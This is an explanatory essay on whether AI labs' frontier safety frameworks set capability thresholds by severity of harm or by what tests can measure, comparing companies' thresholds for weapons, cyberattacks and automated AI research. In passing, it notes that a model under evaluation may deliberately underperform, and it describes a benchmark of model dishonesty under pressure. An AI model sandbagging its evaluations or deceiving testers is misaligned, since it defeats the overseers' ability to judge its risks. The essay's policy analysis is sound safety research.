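# Whether capability thresholds in AI lab safety policies follow real-world severity or what can be measured

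## What a capability threshold is and how it relates to harm

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model's developer says the model needs stronger safeguards. A typical example is the ability to help someone with only basic technical training make a biological weapon. Companies set out their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, published policies for managing the most severe risks of their most capable ("frontier") models. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more did so later. Twelve frameworks were public by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

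Frameworks began as voluntary documents but now have some legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that requires them to give the regulator a framework.

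A model that crosses a threshold needs protections that a slightly weaker model does not, so the position of the threshold matters. Companies may have placed their thresholds where harm would become severe, or where a test happened to exist.

### From threat model to safeguard

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a framework as a conditional promise: if a model has capability X, the company will have safeguards Y in place or delay the model.

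Setting a capability threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause a given harm, by what general route, and what the AI would add. Analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how a model could help cause it, or start with what models can do and ask how someone might misuse it. Good threat modelling usually does both, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The starting point matters because known capabilities have often already been measured.

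The company derives the threshold from the threat model, as the ability that would let the people in question take the route. Google DeepMind, for instance, looks for the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need. The company then runs evaluations, which are any tests or studies that help it judge whether a model has reached the threshold. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program scores automatically or against an answer key. In red-teaming, experts probe the model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Controlled trials, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, are slower and cost far more. A wet-lab trial is a study of this general kind in which people do real but safe laboratory work.

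The developer then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, though the evidence may not settle the question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft. Others restrict use, for example by filtering out dangerous requests. Many frameworks then require the developer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

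Companies differ on what should happen if the safeguards are not ready, and Anthropic has changed its position. Its first policy committed it to pause development and deployment in that case, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, the company separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declines to commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

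In principle, the threat model comes before the test. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they arrived at them. A reader of a framework often cannot tell whether the company started with the threat model or wrote it later to fit an existing test.

### The threshold and its test

Arguments about frameworks often conflate a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do in the world, with a test, which is a procedure that somebody runs on the model. Either could follow what can be measured even if the other did not.

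Karnofsky argues that a good capability threshold rests on a plausible threat model and covers a capability that carries a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. Separately, its description should be exact enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as the dangerous one. Tests that are easier to run are useful as long as a model would have to pass them before it could pass the limit eval.

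It is reasonable to want a threshold to be testable, since nobody could act on one that nobody could check. The EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk that "are measurable". The concern is whether companies chose where to set a threshold based on which tests were available.

A company can base a threshold on how severe a harm would be, but test only part of what the threshold covers. One of Anthropic's current thresholds concerns AI that could automate research in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, the company evaluates only research on AI itself. It says this is partly because AI research is easier to assess and suits the current strengths of AI systems, and partly because faster AI research could by itself bring on the other threats quickly.

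In other cases, the test is almost the same as the threshold. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most developers, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their frameworks. When a company defines its threshold as a benchmark score, the threshold inherits any flaw in the benchmark.

Loose wording has a similar effect, but it is harder to see. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the complaint that observers could reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's first framework. If the wording doesn't specify a level, whoever designs the test has to choose one. The test may then set the threshold in practice, even if the threshold was written with severity in mind.

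### How to read a test result

The relevant measure for misuse is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Uplift depends on which tools are used as the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with those available in 2023, while Meta and Amazon compare theirs with whatever else is currently available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can allow "risk creep", in which each model adds little risk beyond that of existing tools but the total risk keeps rising.

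A benchmark scores a model's answers without a human user trying to put them into practice, so it does not measure uplift. Some of what the user needs may be tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and by working with others and find hard to put into words. Written questions can hardly test for it. Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them.

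An easy test can support a rule-out, which is the use of a poor result to show that a model is not dangerous. If a model cannot answer basic questions about a subject, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through practical work in it. A good result does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may still lack other things the task demands. Karnofsky thought easy tests were adequate for the models of 2024 for this reason, but expected them to lose their value as models improved, because passing an easy test is neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger.

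A model can score poorly on a capability test even if it has the capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the model may refuse to answer or deliberately underperform, or the testers may have prompted it badly. For misuse, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds the condition that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. This is hard to meet once anyone can download the model's weights, because attackers then have much the same access as evaluators.

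### A bottleneck in numbers

A bottleneck is the part of a process that most limits whether the whole succeeds. Simple arithmetic shows why it matters which part a test covers. Suppose that an undertaking has four steps and fails if any of them fails. A certain person completes the steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.02, where each figure is the chance of completing that step after completing the ones before it. The chance of overall success is the product:

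0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0072, or 0.72%.

Now give this person an AI model that helps with some of the steps.

| What the model changes | Overall success | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72% | 1 |
| Third step rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.30% | 1.8 |
| Third step becomes certain | 1.44% | 2 |
| First three steps all become certain | 2.00% | 2.8 |
| Last step rises from 0.02 to 0.2 | 7.20% | 10 |

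Raising the probability of one step from *p* to *q* multiplies the overall probability by *q*/*p*. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, help with that step can multiply the overall probability by at most 1/*p*, which is 2 for the third step and 50 for the last.

A test of the third step alone would show a large gain of 40 percentage points, even though the person would still fail almost 99 times in 100. Raising the probability of success on the last step to 0.2 is a gain of only 18 points on that step, but it makes overall success ten times as likely. If the model helped only with the last step, evaluators who tested only the third would report no uplift.

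The same arithmetic explains what makes a rule-out strong. If evaluators can show that a model leaves the chance of completing the last step at 2%, the chance of completing the whole sequence cannot exceed 2%, however much the model helps with the other steps. But they have to identify the bottleneck correctly, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers may not. The bottleneck also varies between actors. For someone who already completes the last step nine times in ten, it is the third step, so that would be the right step to test.

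### Likelihood and severity

All of this concerns likelihood, the chance that an event happens. Severity is how much harm the event would do if it happened, including deaths, damage and whether anyone could reverse it. Governments sometimes put figures on it: the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. Risk combines likelihood and severity, and a simple way to do so is to calculate expected harm:

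expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds.

A capability test provides evidence about the middle term. Suppose two undertakings share the four probabilities above and attract equally many attempts, but success does 10 units of damage in one and 10,000 in the other. Every test of the four steps would give identical results for both, yet their expected harm would differ by a factor of 1,000. Even if a model made the less damaging undertaking ten times as likely to succeed, its expected harm would be a hundredth of that of the more damaging one without AI help.

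*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's guide for the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is the expertise and resources the actor uses to reach it, and AI can add rungs. The height of the gate represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be.

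Companies have to account for severity earlier, when they choose their threat models and decide which outcomes deserve a threshold. They could instead state their limits as a likelihood and severity of harm, but few have done so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains why. It describes capability as an indirect proxy for risk and recommends it as a compromise, partly because companies can measure capability more easily than they can estimate risk. Ease of measurement therefore helped determine what kind of threshold companies adopted, but this doesn't show that it also determined which capabilities they chose or how high they set the level.

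### What each answer predicts

If severity decided the thresholds, we would expect frameworks to cover the most serious credible harms even where no good test exists, and companies to admit that they lack one. Each threshold would be set where a model would remove a bottleneck for an identified actor, and the harms behind the thresholds would be roughly as severe across domains. When models saturated a benchmark, the company would keep the threshold where it was and either look for a harder test or treat the model as having crossed it. The company would move the threshold in response to new evidence about harm.

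If measurability determined thresholds, we would expect them to cluster in fields with ready-made tests and describe the skills those tests score. Grave harms that are hard to test would be missing or described only vaguely. Companies would say little about the size of the harm behind each threshold, and they would rewrite the threshold itself when a benchmark became saturated.

Companies build tests for the dangers that worry them most, so a threshold with a good test is weak evidence of whether the company chose it because the harm is severe or because the capability can be measured. Severe harms with poor tests and lesser harms with good tests are more informative, because the two explanations predict different thresholds in those cases.

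Both answers could also be partly right, if companies write thresholds based on severity but choose tests based on what they can measure. The thresholds would then sound reasonable but have little effect, because companies would base their decisions on proxies. As models passed the easier tests, companies would increasingly say that they could not rule out a danger.

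## What the published thresholds say

The wording of a threshold can show whether the company wrote it with a particular actor, size of harm and bottleneck in mind, or only a skill that a test can score.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but the company was still applying it in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the company's first to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

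Of the twelve frameworks in METR's collection, all but Cohere's, Naver's and NVIDIA's contain capability thresholds. The wording below for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI is what METR quoted in December 2025. Some of it may have changed since, because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

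### How much harm the companies have in mind

A severity floor is the smallest harm a framework covers. OpenAI sets its floor in a footnote, which counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company calls this a high bar and addresses lesser harms in other safety work.

The floor applies to the whole framework, so it should hold for every threshold. OpenAI's High thresholds mark capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a model that reaches one needs safeguards before release. Critical thresholds mark capabilities that open an unprecedented route to severe harm. A model that reaches one also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

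OpenAI also has a second, much lower floor. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident. The figures match those in California's Senate Bill 53, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

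Both documents describe help to novices with known biological and chemical threats in almost the same words. But the minimum harm set by the older document is at least 40 times the newer one's in casualties and 200 times in damage, even taking "thousands" as two thousand and "hundreds of billions" as two hundred billion. An attack with a known chemical weapon that killed 60 people would meet the newer document's minimum and fall far short of the older one's. Nearly identical descriptions of a capability can therefore refer to very different amounts of harm.

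Anthropic sets a minimum severity for only one of its thresholds. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers those that could cause events with "consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", which killed millions of people. For known chemical and biological weapons, it requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages" but gives no figure. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves legal definitions to separate compliance documents.

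An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's main floor but fall well below Anthropic's floor for novel weapons. Anthropic's wording does not specify whether 5,000 deaths from a known weapon would count as catastrophic.

The thresholds that METR quotes from the other five companies contain no figures for deaths or damage. Most of these companies use adjectives instead. Google DeepMind refers to harm at "severe scale", and Meta to "medium-impact" and "high-impact" weapons. Microsoft separates two of its levels largely by an adjective. It rates helping an expert develop and deliver a novel weapon as High, and helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous" one as Critical.

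### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds in this domain, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic (2026) reworded CB-2 in May 2026 to match its threat model better. The threshold is unusually specific. It concerns a well-resourced team, which might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic puts the number of such specialists in the hundreds.

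In the tables below, "none" under harm means the threshold doesn't specify its own size of harm, though the framework's general floor may still apply. In the first table, the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon thresholds also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What they could then do | Size of harm named | Bottleneck named | Test or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
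| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain known weapons, and deploy them | "Catastrophic damages" | No | No |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy novel weapons without a leading specialist | At least comparable to COVID-19 | Yes, scarce expertise | No |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known threats | None | No | No |
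| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or have the model produce a threat itself | Possibly millions of deaths | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause more harm in set scenarios | "Severe scale" | No | No |
| Meta, outcome 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex scientific and laboratory work | "Medium-impact" weapons | Partly, laboratory skill | No |
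| Meta, outcomes 2 and 3 | Well-resourced groups | Produce high-impact weapons, or develop novel ones faster | "High-impact" weapons | No | No |
| Microsoft, High | Someone with a science education, or an expert | Develop and deliver a known weapon, or a novel one for the expert | None | No | No |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person, or an expert | Develop and deliver a known weapon, or develop a more dangerous novel one for the expert | "Highly dangerous" (novel threats only) | No | No |
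| Amazon | A non-expert | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | None | Partly, expert instruction | No |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | None | No | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

Most companies have a threshold for how much a model can help people without specialist training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) described this as an emerging consensus among six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The shared criterion was whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources.

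The Forum said this consensus left "significant" help undefined, so each developer had to judge for itself, and also left open the right baseline for comparison. The companies fully agreed only that it was important to measure help to low-skilled people, though several also had thresholds for experts. The Forum added that information alone might not get someone past practical obstacles such as getting access to a laboratory and materials. It therefore recommended using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

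It also recommended "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model helps with known obstacles significantly better than other resources do. The industry's guidance on evidence therefore includes bottlenecks, but few of the thresholds mention one.

The companies' thresholds still largely converge. Anthropic kept its threshold for people with basic technical training in July 2026, although it had removed radiological and nuclear weapons and added the condition about catastrophic damage. OpenAI repeated its wording about novices in its May 2026 governance framework. The relevant wording at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft was the same in May and December 2025. Magic and G42, which were not in the Forum's comparison, also have thresholds for non-experts.

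Google DeepMind has moved away from the common wording. In May 2025 its threshold referred to a "low-resourced actor" and a "mass casualty event", but by December it referred to actors with low to medium resources and additional expected harm at severe scale. Because this describes actors by their resources rather than their expertise, it might include a poor specialist and exclude a rich amateur. xAI's threshold does not describe a human user.

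The companies that do refer to expertise define its levels differently. Anthropic counts an undergraduate science degree as a "basic" technical background, while Microsoft counts someone with that degree as "medium-skilled." Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" could be an accomplished scientist from another field. A trial with science graduates would therefore be directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold but less relevant to Microsoft's Critical level, part of which concerns people with low skills.

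The wording of a threshold also changes how much a model must do to cross it. The Forum's summary joins its verbs with "or", so a model that helped significantly with only one part of the undertaking could count. Anthropic and Amazon use "and", so the person must both have a weapon and deploy it. OpenAI's High threshold requires only that the person create a threat, and Meta's first outcome is success at difficult scientific work. A model that removed every obstacle except the last could cross some of these thresholds while the chance of an actual attack stayed low.

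### Cyberattacks

Five of the seven companies have cyber thresholds. Anthropic's policy contains none, and xAI had none in the wording METR quoted. Several of the others refer to zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What they could then do | Size of harm named | Bottleneck named | Test or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Automate whole attacks on fairly well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | None | Yes, limits on scaling attacks | No |
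| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified, as the model needs little or no human guidance | Exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out novel attacks | "Catastrophe" | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Not specified | Carry out high-impact attacks | "Severe scale" | No | No |
| Meta, outcomes 1 to 3 | Not specified | Break into well-protected company networks, exploit critical zero-days before defenders fix them, or run scams at scale | "Widespread economic damage" (scams only) | No | No |
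| Microsoft, High | People with low to medium skill | Carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | None | No | No |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert | Exploit major flaws, or use novel strategies against well-protected targets for the expert | None | No | No |
| Amazon | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | Find new high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | None | No | No |

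A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and no other threshold in the three domains uses the word "bottlenecks". OpenAI's threshold gives examples of what such a model might automate but doesn't specify who would benefit. Its governance framework refers to help for "small organizations", which gives evaluators a clearer idea of whose performance to compare with and without the model.

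Most cyber thresholds indicate how hard the target is to attack more clearly than how much damage an attack would do. "Reasonably hardened" and "fully patched" describe how well a system is defended, and a well-defended system may hold little of value. OpenAI explains its High threshold by saying that automation could multiply existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It does not explain how that would cause thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

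Meta's comparisons are more definite, but they concern effort. Its zero-day scenario covers flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find, on average. The model must also find and exploit them quickly, or for significantly less than similar services cost on the black market. An evaluator could use these conditions, but would learn little from them about how much harm would follow.

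### Automated AI research

The thresholds for automated AI research concern models that could do the work of AI researchers or speed it up. Such models would mostly help the company's own staff, and the danger is the other capabilities that faster research could lead to. Meta has no separate threshold for automated research but considers it when evaluating other capabilities. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, has no threshold for it either.

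| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model could then do | Size of harm named | Bottleneck named | Test or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not specified | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Threats to international security or the global balance of power | No | No, but a rate of progress |
| OpenAI, High | Every OpenAI researcher | Match the effect of giving each one a skilled engineer as an assistant | None | No | No |
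| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified | Automate AI research fully, or produce a new generation in a fifth of the time | Risks to human control of AI | No | No, but a rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Not specified | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with the past | None | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Not specified | Replace any Google team that works on AI capabilities | None | No | No |
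| Microsoft, Critical | Not specified | Automate the whole research process | None | No | No |
| Amazon | Not specified | Replace researchers and automate the development of dangerous models | Faster development of enhanced weapons and cyberattack methods | No | No |

The thresholds have similar descriptions but different cost conditions, so the same model could cross one and not another. Anthropic counts a model as a replacement for its researchers if the model's costs are within a factor of five of theirs. Google DeepMind requires approximately comparable costs, and Microsoft requires a fraction of the cost of human labour. A model that could do all the work at three times the human cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not the other two.

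Anthropic and OpenAI also state how much faster progress would have to become. Anthropic's figure is a doubling, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In its example, the computing power and efficiency behind models normally improve by a combined factor of 9 in a year. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when a single year brings that much.

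The rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, is a substantial cause of the doubling.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a larger acceleration. A model crosses it if it produces a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and the company sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator", since OpenAI can confirm the change only after it has happened. A model can also cross the threshold by what OpenAI calls a leading indicator, which is an AI agent better than any human research scientist.

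Google DeepMind's acceleration level has the same limitation, because it applies once someone has used a model to speed up AI development. A company cannot tell whether it has crossed thresholds like these just by testing a new model before release. It also has to track its own rate of progress and judge what caused any change.

### Descriptions and benchmark limits

Unlike the other six companies, xAI wrote a benchmark result into its framework. It worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to develop an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI accepts a model for deployment only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. For loss of control, xAI similarly requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with those it gives under pressure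 to lie.

These limits are easy to apply. If the biology and chemistry benchmark contained 200 restricted questions, a model could answer 9 and still pass, but would fail at 10. No other company states its threshold as clearly.

But xAI's limits measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. A model that knew little biology and tried to answer 20 of the 200 questions would fail, while a far more knowledgeable model that answered 5 would pass. The limit applies to how often a model gives answers it should withhold, so xAI can meet it by training the model to refuse. Anyone who got round the refusals would still have access to everything the model knew. The MASK limit also concerns behaviour, and a model that was honest in most of its answers could still be capable of serious deception.

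For cyberattacks, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy because outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional. It was still looking for "critical steps" at which it could enforce restrictions, like those it said it had identified for chemical and biological weapons. xAI had evidently thought about the obstacles to building a weapon, even though they are not part of its numerical limit.

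METR groups Magic, a company that builds AI coding systems, with xAI because both emphasise benchmarks. Magic's descriptions of dangerous cyber capability also contain numbers, but they describe real-world effects. In one example, a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. In another, it gives a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. Magic calls these levels illustrative and promises to develop detailed evaluations before it deploys frontier coding models.

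The other companies keep their thresholds separate from their tests. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while understanding of AI risk was still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

OpenAI does set scores in advance, but they are separate from the capability thresholds themselves. It runs automated tests as proxies for a dangerous capability and gives each an "indicative threshold", a result that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then considers all the evidence and can ask for slower studies, such as work with outside experts or in a laboratory. If no test reaches its indicative threshold, the group may treat that as enough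 to rule out High or Critical capability and ask for no further studies.

The tests may also cover less than the threshold. OpenAI has joint thresholds for biological and chemical risks, but it prioritises biological evaluations and uses their results as the indicator for both, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe.

### Across the three domains

Of the 25 rows in the tables, only xAI's contains a test score. Two rows, both about novel biological threats, give a size of harm that a reader could compare with a known event or a number of deaths. Anthropic's CB-2 refers to COVID-19, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology refers to millions of deaths. The thresholds for known weapons, cyberattacks and automated research give no comparable measure, although OpenAI's general floor applies to all of its thresholds.

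The biological and chemical thresholds are the most likely to indicate who would get help. Ten of their eleven rows do so, compared with three of the seven for cyberattacks. In automated research, only OpenAI's High threshold does, because most of the others describe a model that replaces researchers.

The thresholds rarely name a bottleneck explicitly. Anthropic names scarce expertise in CB-2, and OpenAI refers to limits on the scale of cyber operations. Meta and Amazon come close in biology and chemistry by mentioning laboratory work and expert instruction. The remaining 21 rows describe what a person or model could do, but not what currently prevents it.

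## The labs' case that thresholds start from severe harm

The companies' best defence of such sparse wording is that a threshold is the conclusion of a longer argument. On this account, they start from a threat model and choose their tests last. No single test settles whether a model has the ability, so the company weighs all the evidence it can gather. If this is right, a poor test leaves the company unsure whether a model has reached the threshold but does not change the threshold.

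### Threat models before tests

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first builds a threat model of the severe harms that could arise in each area of risk it tracks, then sets thresholds at the capabilities that would meaningfully increase the risk of those harms. It applies its main severity floor at this stage, so a harm below that floor should not get a threshold, however easy it is to test for.

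The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence as common practice among its members. A company picks broad areas of concern, then works with specialists on scenarios of how a threat could arise and cause severe harm. These scenarios inform the evaluations. The scenarios usually draw on historical data and on experts' analysis of what models will be able to do, so expected capability influences which threats a company studies. But a company can expect a capability before anyone has a test for it, and it has good reason to ignore harms that AI would not increase.

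Anthropic also describes the threat model for novel weapons before the models' capabilities in its February 2026 Risk Report, one of its periodic assessments of the danger from all its models. This order is weak evidence, because a company could present the threat model first even if it wrote it last. There is stronger evidence in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), where the company sets a threshold for automated research and then adds that it may be sensible to introduce "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds that call for lighter safeguards. Anthropic knew that it could set a more measurable threshold and still kept the harder-to-measure one as its main level.

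### Testing what holds attackers back

The Forum's bottleneck assessments connect tests to threat models, because experts on the threat identify which abilities to test. For example, if experts think novices fail for lack of practical laboratory skill, the assessment tests whether the model enables novices to do laboratory work. If it does not, the company can argue that the obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. If it does, the company can add safeguards as a precaution or investigate further.

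Before these assessments, the company usually compares the new model with older ones on general benchmarks, which takes less work. A model that is clearly weaker than one the company already considers safe may need no further testing. If the comparison is inconclusive, the company can run a bottleneck assessment. When it can no longer identify any obstacle that the model doesn't remove, it can run a threat simulation, in which people attempt a safe version of much of the scenario with and without the model.

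This supports the companies' case, because the difficult decisions depend on tests that nobody could design without a threat model. Experts may still pick the wrong bottleneck, but the Forum notes that threat simulations do not rely on that choice, and suggests that companies can also check it with controlled trials.

### From fixed tests to an argument

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, fixed more of the testing in advance. It specified placeholder tasks, representing two to eight hours of an expert's work, for judging whether a model could work autonomously. It also mentioned a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale.

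In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy. It reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks with tests it thought were better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. In one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer, and it acknowledged that its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer. It decided that the policy needed more flexibility.

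Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described a new policy that defined thresholds as abilities and attached required safeguards to them. One threshold was the ability to carry out complex AI research independently. Under such a policy, the company has to argue from whatever evidence it can gather that a model is still far from having the ability, so the tests can change while the threshold stays the same.

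Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May 2026, describes how the company now reaches a decision. Anthropic gathers automated evaluations, uplift trials, red-teaming by outside experts and other third-party assessments, and examines versions of the model from different points in training. Its specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then makes the final decision.

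This flexibility helped once the quick biology tests stopped being informative, as Karnofsky had expected of easy tests. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that its models passed most of them, but that this didn't settle how much risk the models posed. If Anthropic had defined its threshold by those tests, it would have had to declare the threshold crossed or rewrite it. Instead, it applied the safeguards as a precaution and kept its threshold, which is based on whether a model can help people with basic technical training.

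The disadvantage is that outsiders have less to check. Anthropic admits that preset capability levels turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It also accepts that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide whether a company's arguments are adequate. Until they do, the company that writes the threshold also selects the evidence and judges the result. A company could therefore base a threshold on severe harm and still apply it leniently.

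### The rewriting of CB-2

CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, is a good test of the companies' account because Anthropic rewrote it without changing the safeguards attached to it. Its forerunner, from March 2025, concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covered threat actors in general. Anthropic replaced that wording on 26 May 2026.

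| Part of the threshold | April 2026 | Since May 2026 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Substitutes for scarce human expertise | Harder to cross |
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
| What they could then do | Create or obtain weapons, and deploy them | Complete the whole process from design to deployment | Harder to cross |
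| Main barrier | Not stated | Expertise held by a small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds | Harder to cross, as help with other barriers may not count |
| Point of comparison | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier to cross than with a baseline that moves |
| Size of harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |

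The change in the last row appears to lower the minimum severity considerably. The new wording covers a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 but no more, which the old wording excluded.

The revision also did not obviously make CB-2 easier to test. A controlled trial could measure whether a model significantly helps a team, but testing whether it can replace a world-leading specialist requires a comparison with such specialists, whom Anthropic itself describes as scarce. This counts against the idea that the company moved the threshold towards something it could already measure.

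In its change log, Anthropic calls this a revision to better fit its threat model, but in the Opus 4.8 system card it says the change clarifies what it had always intended. It adds that its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also show that they had not crossed the new one.

That assurance covers past models, but a future model could cross one version of the threshold and not the other. If a model gave a capable team valuable help at many points, including with weapons far worse than COVID-19, but could not replace a leading specialist, it might cross the old threshold but would not cross the new one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold and not the old one.

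### Whether scarce expertise is the only barrier

In *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents, criticises the revision. He argues that the new wording is based on a single bottleneck and on the assumption that nobody could develop a novel weapon without overcoming it. He thinks many barriers together protect the public, and that a well-funded state might succeed with specialists who are good but not among the world's best. He also doubts that a model has to support the whole process to be dangerous.

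Mowshowitz calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass, but this overlooks its lower severity floor. He is probably still right that models will cross it later than the old one, since a model is likely to give useful partial help before it can replace a leading specialist.

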